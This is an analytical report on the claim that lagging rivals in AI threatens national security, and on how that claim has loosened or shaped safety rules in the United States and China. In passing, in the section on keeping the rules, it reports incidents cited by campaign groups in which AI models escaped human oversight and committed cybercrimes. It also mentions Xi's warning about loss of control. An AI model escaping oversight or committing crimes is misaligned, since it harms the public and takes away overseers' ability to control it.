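# The argument that falling behind in AI is itself a security risk, and its effect on safety regulation

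## What the falling-behind argument says

Since about 2022, governments have come to treat falling behind in artificial intelligence (AI) as a security danger, separate from any harm that AI systems might do. Many officials and AI companies argue that safety rules that slow a country's developers therefore make the country less secure, and that the government should relax them. Versions of this falling-behind argument are made in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and London, but the feared loss differs. American officials mostly worry about losing a lead to China, while European and British officials worry about depending on AI that foreigners control. In China, the slogan is that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

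Proponents argue that armies, intelligence agencies and the people who defend computer networks will rely more and more on AI. A country whose models are worse than a rival's, or whose institutions use them less, will be weaker in all of that work and may not catch up for years. Safety rules, they say, slow developers down and raise their costs, and the rival's government will not put the same burden on its own companies. Each rule therefore gives the rival time, and the country loses more security that way than it gains from the harm the rule prevents. They conclude that the government should loosen the rule.

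President Donald Trump made a brief version of the argument on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order that would have let the government look at powerful new models before their release. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

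### Safety obligations, and safety as against security

A safety obligation is a legal duty on companies that build or use AI, intended to prevent harm. It might require a company to test a model, publish a safety plan, report accidents, obtain a licence or pay for damage. The most disputed obligations concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

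Some of these duties are fairly light. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A company can meet these duties without waiting for permission to release a model. Heavier duties were before Congress in December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a MONITOR Act that would require approval before release, and a SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

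"Safety" here means protection from harm that an AI system causes. "Security" means protection of a state from hostile actors. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so readers of Chinese official texts have to infer the meaning from context. The two meanings overlap in English as well. A model that can break into banks is a safety problem for the company that built it and a security problem for the country whose banks are at risk. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. That alarmed some federal officials, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) credits more powerful models of this kind with prompting the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. Security concerns can therefore be as much a reason to support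 testing as to oppose it.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. A lag in AI is a serious and lasting loss of security.
2. Safety obligations cause a lag or deepen one.
3. Rivals will not accept similar limits.
4. The security lost through the lag exceeds the security that the obligations provide.

Therefore the government should loosen the obligations.

The argument depends on the disadvantage being "lasting", because one that disappears within months is a poor reason to accept a danger that might be permanent. It also depends on the premise about rivals, which is easy to overlook. If the rival adopted the same limits, developers on both sides would slow down and neither country would fall behind. If the first three premises are true, a safety obligation does some harm to security, but the argument still needs the comparison in premise 4 to establish that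 the harm is too great.

The main scholarly account of this reasoning is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that giving up safety oversight brings national security through AI dominance. Governments that hold this belief, he writes, plan to "win first, tidy up later". He says it rests on three assumptions, which correspond closely to premises 1, 2 and 4: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that safety rules take enough time or money to matter in the race, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away. He calls the second the "Low Drag Assumption", a confusing name because the people who hold it believe the drag is high. He thinks all three are wrong, though he concedes that badly designed rules do slow companies down.

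Abiri does not list the assumption that rivals would not restrain themselves separately, but he quotes a clear statement of it. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that an earlier order by President Joe Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

Abiri also criticizes a more extreme version of the argument than its supporters need to defend. He summarizes the doctrine as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Few ministers would agree. A minister could consistently accept the four premises about one slow, clumsy rule and still keep all the other rules. This modest form of the argument is the strongest, and refuting the sweeping doctrine would not refute it.

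### A 60-day testing law

A hypothetical law would require developers to spend 60 days testing a frontier model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid. How would a supporter of the falling-behind argument object?

A proponent would start by arguing that if the country's agencies and companies get each new model late, the people defending its networks work with older tools than the people attacking them. But the proponent also has to explain why this disadvantage would last. A fixed wait before every release produces a fixed lag. For the lag to grow, the wait would also have to slow work on the next model, perhaps by depriving the developer of income or of what it learns from users.

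Next she would say that the law causes the lag. That depends on what the developer would have done without the law. If it already tests its models for several weeks, much of the legal waiting period adds no delay. The hypothetical law also forbids release but not use, so the developer's own engineers could keep using the model to build its successor, and the government might have access to it during the tests.

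Her case is good if the rival country has no such law and its companies release models as soon as they are ready. If the rival makes its own companies wait for a comparable check, the lag shrinks or disappears.

Finally, some of the tests will catch a model that would have helped a criminal gang or a hostile state. Someone who accepts the argument must believe that having every model sooner is worth more than stopping those few. Whether it is depends on how often the tests find something, how bad it would have been, and what a rival could do with the extra time.

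### Agreeing about the danger, keeping the rules

Plenty of people accept that a lag would be dangerous and still want safety obligations. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to the Deseret News story *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill with independent audits and incident reporting and promised that it would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both men reject the idea that obligations must cause a lag. Their assurances as politicians don't prove anything about how much an audit delays a model, but they show that the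 position is coherent. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) defend it at more length, arguing that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

Others dispute how the argument weighs costs and benefits. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory safety standards, partly on national security grounds. The groups pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. If such incidents threaten the country, then loosening the obligations that prevent them makes it less secure.

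The same group can even accept the argument for one rule and reject it for another. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI able to outsmart and outcompete humanity), does this in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. It calls a purely domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament", because rivals would keep building. Yet it wants countries to ban superintelligence even if they act alone, arguing that an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it.

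Even if all four premises hold for the 60-day law, they do not show that loosening it is the best remedy. The government could instead hire more testers and finish the work in three weeks, or make up the lost time some other way.

### Three claims that resemble it

Speakers often mix the falling-behind argument with the claim that regulation reduces jobs and growth. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Trump on 21 May moving straight from the lead over China to the "tremendous numbers of jobs" that AI was bringing. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that state laws could hurt both economic competitiveness and national security, in a sentence quoted by Abiri. The two claims are separate. If the country had no rivals, the complaint about jobs and growth would still apply but the one about security would not.

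People who argue that a country should invest more in AI also describe a race. But a government can fund chips, power stations and researchers without changing any safety obligation. Someone who thinks falling behind is dangerous has a good reason to support this spending, but has a reason to cut safety rules only if they also accept premises 2, 3 and 4.

The falling-behind argument is harder to separate from the claim that a safety-minded country should lead so that it can set rules that make AI safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri reads this as encouragement to accelerate, and he counts the hope of imposing rules later, from a position of strength, as part of the Regulation Sacrifice. But a person can oppose a pause and still favour testing. In its 2025 advice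 to the government, which Abiri also quotes, Anthropic asked for both fewer regulatory barriers to rapid deployment and federal agencies able to assess powerful models quickly. Someone who wants to lead in order to set rules might well keep the 60-day law in the meantime, while someone who makes the falling-behind argument wants it loosened now.

### Five ways to loosen an obligation

A government that accepts the argument has five options for changing the invented law, and it does not have to repeal anything.

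| Form of loosening | What becomes of the 60-day testing law |
|---|---|
| Postpone | It stays as written but takes effect later |
| Narrow | It covers fewer models or fewer dangers, or the testing period shrinks |
| Drop | The legislature repeals it, or abandons the bill before passing it |
| Override | A national law cancels testing laws that individual states have passed |
| Make voluntary | The government asks for 60 days of testing, and a developer may refuse |

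Real cases fit the table less neatly. The British government postponed its AI bill, but Abiri attributes the delay to fear of scaring off investment, which is the claim about growth. When China narrowed its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its safety requirements, soon after taking office in 2025.

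Overriding state laws with a federal rule, which lawyers call pre-emption, has proved harder. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which its backers said was needed to avoid losing the race to China, but it never became law. A draft bill in June 2026 would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By December 2026 the mood in Congress had shifted, and none of the three main frontier AI bills that Hashim and his co-authors compare would override stronger state laws.

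The United States currently takes a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance. Voluntary arrangements can still include specific commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a separate, legally nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors.

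### When to credit the argument with a change in the rules

A government may loosen a rule after a speech about China even if China was not the reason. To credit the falling-behind argument with the change, one needs to know whether the argument appears in the official text as a reason, whether the timing fits, and whether the government had other reasons.

The official text is only a starting point, because governments choose their stated reasons with an audience in mind. Dong (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that naming the greatest AI risk has become a form of international competition, in which each power stresses the dangers that suit its own position. A government's stated fear of falling behind calls for the same suspicion. Companies have their own motives too, because lighter rules save them money whether or not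 the country becomes more secure. Motives are even harder to establish in China, where, as Abiri admits, there are no open hearings to consult and scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive drafts.

The order that Trump called off in May is a good test case. On the day of the planned ceremony, he publicly gave the lead over China as his reason, so his statement and its timing are both consistent with the argument. The text he signed in June is vaguer. It credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it never mentions China. There are also other explanations for calling off the May order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive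 Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, repeats reports that Sacks had raised concerns, and adds that some in the industry wanted the government's access cut to 14 days.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the shelved and signed versions of the order nearly identical. BGR found only two notable differences, the larger of which was a cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. The falling-behind argument probably helped delay the order by twelve days. It may also have helped shorten the access period, but the industry wanted that anyway, and the scheme was voluntary in both versions.

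## China: failing to develop as the greatest threat to security

The Chinese version of the argument is the slogan 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The last two characters, *anquan*, mean both "security" and "safety", so "insecurity" could equally be "lack of safety". In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, translate the slogan as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" and describe it as a phrase often heard in Communist Party circles. The slogan fits well with their theory of when Beijing loosens and tightens its AI rules, but it is harder to say whether it changed any rules.

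### How a line about trade came to be about AI

The idea is older than the worry about AI. In 2014 Xi Jinping, the party's leader, introduced a "holistic" concept of national security that covered the economy and technology as well as the army. That May, in a speech about regional conflict, he told a summit of Asian governments in Shanghai that for most of them development was the greatest security.

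Xi's more usual formula is that security is the precondition of development and development is the guarantee of security. The science minister Yin Hejun quotes it in *强化科技创新对高质量发展的根本支撑* (2024), an article for the *People's Daily*. The slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security keeps only the second half of this formula. An official who wants stricter rules can cite the first half, and one who wants lighter rules can cite the second.

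Premier Li Qiang gave the slogan its current form in Berlin on 19 June 2023, when he told the German president that the biggest risk was non-cooperation and that "the biggest hidden security danger is non-development", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier says biggest risk is non-cooperation* (2023). That afternoon he met executives from Siemens, Volkswagen, BASF and other German companies. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Li Qiang Has Discussions and Exchanges with Representatives of German Business Community* (2023), lists "de-risking", the European policy of depending less on China, among the topics. Li was asking German firms not to cut their ties with China in the name of security, an appeal that had little to do with AI.

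Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, applied the phrase to AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, she made it the title of an analysis of China's generative AI rules. She used it again in May 2024 in her part of *人工智能法* (2024), a symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues on whether China needs an AI law. There she cites, in a footnote, the *People's Daily* report of Li's meeting with the German executives.

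In the symposium, Zhang writes that amid fierce global competition, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She describes China as a "leading chaser", ahead of most countries but behind the United States, and argues that an AI law should therefore lighten the duties of companies that provide AI and leave them some room for error. She would exempt scientific research and free open-source models altogether. Under her proposal, companies that followed the rules could escape administrative and criminal penalties if something went wrong.

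She makes a modest form of the falling-behind argument, since she doesn't want to lighten every rule. Under her proposal, developers of "critical AI" would take on extra duties to assess and disclose risks and to prepare for emergencies. This category covers systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's lives or liberty, and foundation models above a certain level of ability.

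Another contributor to the symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, warns that regulating all AI alike could further slow China's efforts to catch up. She also cites the United States, where President Biden's order on AI, then in force, required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. She reads this as a light touch toward everything already on the market, though David Sacks later attacked the same order as too heavy.

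By the spring of 2024, Yin Hejun had applied a similar slogan to AI, "development is the greatest security", in an essay for a magazine that China's internet regulator oversees. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, Yin called AI the "new focus of global great power competition" and wanted China to improve its governance of AI on that principle. He also asked for equal emphasis on development and governance, and supported AI ethics and international cooperation, so the essay gives little support to deregulation. In his *People's Daily* article that November, Yin described the threat to security as foreign governments cutting China off from technology. His remedy was self-reliance, which requires no change to safety obligations.

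### The draft and final rules of 2023

China's rules on generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) are the best place to look for any effect of the argument on Chinese law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took comments until 10 May (Zhong Lun, *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, 2023). On 13 July, it and six other agencies published the final version, the Interim Measures.

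The Chinese law firm Han Kun set the two texts against each other in Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Three of its lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), explained what the changes meant for companies. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Serving the public in China; research, development and internal use are exempt |
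| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Output that breaks the rules | Provider prevents a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Provider stops it, corrects the model and tells the authorities; no deadline |
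| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | Dropped here, though other internet rules may still require it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every product, before it reaches the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Up to termination of the service, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service; no fine |

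Some of the concessions in the final rules were small. No developer can guarantee that a language model's output is true, and Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard "effectively impossible". The largest fine in the draft was worth about $14,000, a negligible sum for Baidu. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) treats the removal of fines and termination as a sign that the regulator would rather guide companies than punish them. That may be so, but companies still face fines and other penalties under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

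For people worried about frontier models, the exemption for research and internal use is a bigger concession. The draft was already aimed at public services, so part of the change is clarification, but Duan and colleagues think it greatly reduced the burden on companies that are still developing a model. Under the final text, a company can train a model of any power and use it internally without an assessment. A model that is good at breaking into computer networks, or that its operators can't reliably stop, might do damage during that internal use.

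The final text kept almost all of the content rules. Output must still uphold "core socialist values", and must not incite people to overthrow the state or split the country. The regulator deleted a vague ban on content that might disrupt the economic or social order. But providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, and the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Duan and his colleagues say the final text lightened the duty of transparency because it dropped a detailed article on disclosure. Much of that article reappears in the one on inspections, which requires providers to explain the source, size and labelling of their training data, and how their algorithms work, when officials ask.

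Abiri's claim that China dropped blanket licensing isn't literally true, because the draft contained no licence requirement. It required every provider to apply for a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch, which has much the same effect as licensing if the regulator can keep a product off the market until it passes. The final version narrowed that duty, so Abiri is right that the rules were relaxed. The final version also requires providers to obtain a licence where another law requires one, but according to Duan and colleagues, no law then did so for generative AI as such.

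The narrowing was smaller in practice than it looks, because a chatbot that anyone in China can use is plainly able to shape public opinion. The leading models, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM, still went through security review and registration. By Singer and Sheehan's count, companies filed 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. A February 2024 technical standard, which *The State of AI Safety in China* expected to guide the assessments, requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and 96 percent of those samples to comply. Most of the standard is about political and other forbidden content. It mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks but includes no concrete measures against them. Concordia AI judged that even after the loosening, Chinese companies carried compliance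 costs that most other countries did not impose.

### Did the slogan change the rules?

Li Qiang's remark in Berlin came too late to explain much about the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved them at a meeting on 23 May, nearly four weeks before Li spoke, according to its official notice, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The other ministries still had to agree and may have changed the wording in June, but the regulator had settled on a text less than two weeks after the comment period closed.

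A Politburo meeting on 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, is a better candidate. Han Xuzhi, another contributor to the symposium, quotes Xi as saying there that China should take the development of general-purpose AI seriously, build an environment for innovation, and take care to guard against risks. The agency had just published draft rules that no chatbot could obey, and it probably took Xi's remarks as a signal to loosen them.

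The final text, however, doesn't make the falling-behind argument. It gives "equal weight" to development and security, encourages home-grown chips and algorithms, and says nothing about a rival or about China being behind. Duan and colleagues connect its passages on chips and computing power to American restrictions on selling technology to China. In October 2022 the United States had limited exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. The controls had a modest effect at first, according to Singer and Sheehan, but Chinese leaders couldn't have known that when they were deciding what to do about the draft.

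Officials had plenty of other reasons to soften the draft rules on generative AI. The economy had grown only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Scholars held roundtables and proposed amendments, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the final rules, after the internet regulator, a position that indicates influence in the Chinese system. It was also pushing for officials to assess every new regulation's effect on the economy and business confidence. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noted that the rules appeared the day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies, and that the planning agency had endorsed some of those companies'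 projects.

Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason, unrelated to the economy or America. Censors may have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than they first feared, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. If it gives a forbidden answer about Tiananmen, one user reads it, whereas a viral post reaches millions.

*中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study by Kobe University law professor Kawashima (2025), describes a sharp turn from a draft extremely focused on control to a text with more regard for innovation. The turn is indisputable, and fear of falling behind after ChatGPT very likely contributed to it, since the timing and the leadership's attention to general-purpose AI are both consistent with this. But a government with no rival might well have softened the draft too if it had faced the same unemployment figure and lobbyists.

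### The law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it was preparing a comprehensive AI law to submit to the national legislature. The next two planning documents from the legislature's standing committee did not mention the law directly. It reappeared in the State Council's plan of May 2024, still in preparation. Singer and Sheehan say that China delayed the law as part of the wider push for development and instead amended its existing rules bit by bit.

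Scholars filled the gap with drafts of their own. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a "model law" in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. As Zhou Hui, who led the work, describes it in the symposium, the government would keep a "negative list" of risky AI activities, and anyone developing or offering a system on the list would first need a licence. Providers of other systems would only have to file details with the authorities once they had enough users, and pure research and development outside the list would need no filing. Zhou presents this as a way to reduce compliance costs. The model law would still create a real licence, which the 2023 rules lacked, and it would cover development, which those rules exempt.

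Zhang Linghan's group, drawn from seven universities, published its draft in March 2024. A third group, from Nanjing University, published its own on 9 April 2026. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the other two, and leaves the details to later regulations, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). It would prohibit some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classify others as high-risk.

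That same month, two articles in state media argued against having such a law. One said that "conditions are not ripe" and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable". Their reason was that a statute would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. This resembles the falling-behind argument, but it doesn't depend on a foreign rival and could be made in any country.

In October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and places no new duties on developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out. In July 2026 Xi called for new AI laws and regulations, but this did not commit the government to a single comprehensive law. At that point China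 was still governing AI through agency rules, technical standards and clauses in other statutes.

Fear of falling behind does not fully explain the delay. Zhang, the scholar most closely associated with the slogan, is helping to draft a law. In late 2025 she and Zhou wrote an article in *Science* with co-authors who included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They praised the exemptions for research and open-source models, and recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the possibility of extreme misuse.

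### Four periods

Singer and Sheehan propose a general pattern. When Chinese leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they relax their grip and use technology to drive growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. The authors divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | The economy | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Very few |
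| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI; AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | At or near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Open |

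The pattern is roughly what one would expect if Chinese leaders believed the falling-behind argument. In the American version of that argument, President Trump gave the lead over China as a reason *not* to regulate. In Singer and Sheehan's account, by contrast, Chinese leaders become more willing to regulate when they think they have caught up, because they believe they can do so without falling behind.

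Much of what officials imposed, though, had little to do with safety. In the second period they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company, and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The regulation of recommendation algorithms told platforms to spread "positive energy". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticizes later standards from the internet regulator on similar grounds, and warns that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety would be considered unsafe in freer societies. Tighter regulation in Beijing may mean tighter political control, with only incidental protection from AI accidents, or none.

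Four periods give only three turning points, and at two of them, in 2020 and 2022, several things changed at once. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that before 2025 confidence in technology rose and fell with economic growth. Leaders who felt behind therefore also faced a weak economy, and either could have made them loosen the rules.

The paper's own figures for the first period don't fully support this. The economy was growing at around 6.5 percent a year while leaders believed that China was behind, and the rules were light. This is only weak evidence that leaders' confidence affected regulation more than growth did, because hardly anyone had written AI rules yet, in China or anywhere else, so the government had little to loosen.

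The April 2023 draft fits neither explanation well. It was the strictest AI rule China had proposed, and it came out when leaders felt behind and the economy was in trouble. Singer and Sheehan explain that the regulator was following its established habits until others pushed back. That is plausible, but it means leaders' mood takes months to reach the people who write the rules, and if the length of that delay can vary, the theory can fit many dates that would otherwise count against it. Singer and Sheehan also chose where each period begins and ends after they knew what had happened.

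So the history is good evidence that Chinese AI rules can tighten or loosen within a few years, and that officials will give up some control when they think it does too much harm. It can't show how much of the harm they saw was a loss of security to America.

### After DeepSeek

The fourth period is a better test of the two explanations because confidence returned while the economy stayed weak. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier, yet venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. The rules should have tightened if confidence drives regulation, but stayed loose if growth does.

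The government tightened its control over DeepSeek. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees handed in their passports. These measures protect state secrets and do not impose safety obligations.

The new labelling rules are stronger evidence that China tightened regulation after R1. In March 2025 regulators adopted binding measures that, from September, require AI services to label what they generate, both visibly and in the file's metadata. But Chinese rules had required labels on deepfakes since January 2023, and the Interim Measures repeated the requirement, so the new measures extended an existing policy. The Cybersecurity Law amendment that October added no duties, so it is hard to count as tightening.

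In April 2026 China issued two sets of final rules within about a week of each other, and they point in different directions. One set concerns AI companions, which act as a friend or partner to the user. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and excludes tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final rule instead requires the company to intervene with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

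For children the same rule became stricter. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. Concordia AI says the other clauses were softened because industry would have struggled to carry out the originals at scale. That reason is practical and doesn't depend on fear of the United States, since a company with millions of users can't easily put a human into every distressing conversation.

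The other set requires companies, universities and research institutes to form committees that review the ethics of AI projects before they begin. The draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version deleted that condition. The final rule is therefore stricter than the draft, and it covers research, which the 2023 measures had exempted.

Official language was also shifting. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) stated that the industry can develop well and sustainably only if a "safety core" is built into the "development flywheel". This is the first half of Xi's formula, which the slogan omits. Two years earlier, an engineer at CAICT had worried about slowing China down.

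Xi himself went further on AI risk in July 2026, in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He mentioned "loss of control" (失控) and called for systems to monitor technical risks and respond to emergencies. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies the speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The worry was not entirely new in Chinese policy, but earlier statements carried less weight than a public speech by Xi. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a single ministry's code of ethics that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven most senior officials, warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos in early 2025.

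Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group interprets the speech in a way that largely fits Singer and Sheehan's theory. She writes in the DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and that Beijing talks about it more now that the models are approaching the frontier. She allows that Beijing may also have a less flattering motive, since a country that wants to sell its models abroad and lead in global governance has to show foreigners that it shares their worries. Arcesati is more doubtful about what Xi meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech proves that he fears what Western safety researchers fear.

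Xi did not renounce development either. He reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which lets anyone download a model and makes it very hard to recall a dangerous one. Media reports in the same period suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, but Arcesati can't tell whether the motive is safety or fear of giving technology away.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If China imposes binding requirements of this kind while its economy is still weak, confidence will look like the better of the two explanations. Lu noted that, at the time of the speech, China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models.

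## United States: losing the lead to China as the danger

Successive American administrations have agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but they have disagreed about safeguards. Joe Biden's officials thought testing and reporting requirements would help the country keep its lead, while Donald Trump's officials have mostly treated them as a handicap. They disagree about premise 2, the claim that safety obligations cause a lag, and neither side's official texts offer much evidence on it.

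### Leadership with safeguards, 2021 to 2024

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leading AI power within a decade. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission wanted the government to spend far more on AI research, build up domestic chip production, admit more foreign scientists and have the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025. It did not ask for lighter regulation of AI, which was hardly regulated at the time. It also wanted more testing, because soldiers and intelligence analysts won't rely on a system they have no reason to trust.

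Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first federal duty aimed at frontier models. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities, but they could release it without waiting for a response. The first of the order's eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which would take "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The second was that responsible innovation would let the United States lead.

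Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave more prominence to the fear of rivals. It said that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if the government was slow to use AI, and that giving up its technological edge would greatly harm national security. Trump's advisers could have made the same argument, but Biden's remedy was both to adopt AI faster and to test it more. He made the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the main government contact for companies on testing, and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, argued that clear limits would speed agencies up, because officials who don't know what the rules allow tend to hold back.

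That is a real argument about government adoption, but it doesn't show that a reporting duty leaves the companies unaffected.

Democrats spoke of an AI race with China as readily as Republicans did. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in a speech launching his plan for AI safeguards that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for the technology. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, and warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats. Abiri quotes both speeches as signs that fear of falling behind had spread to both parties. The speeches also show that a politician can fear falling behind without favoring deregulation.

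### Dominance as policy

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended frontier developers' duty to report, and is the clearest case of an American president dropping a federal safety obligation on them.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This order dealt with what remained after the revocation, though people often credit it with the revocation itself, as Trump later did. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. Where this would take time, they had to grant every exemption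 the existing rules allowed.

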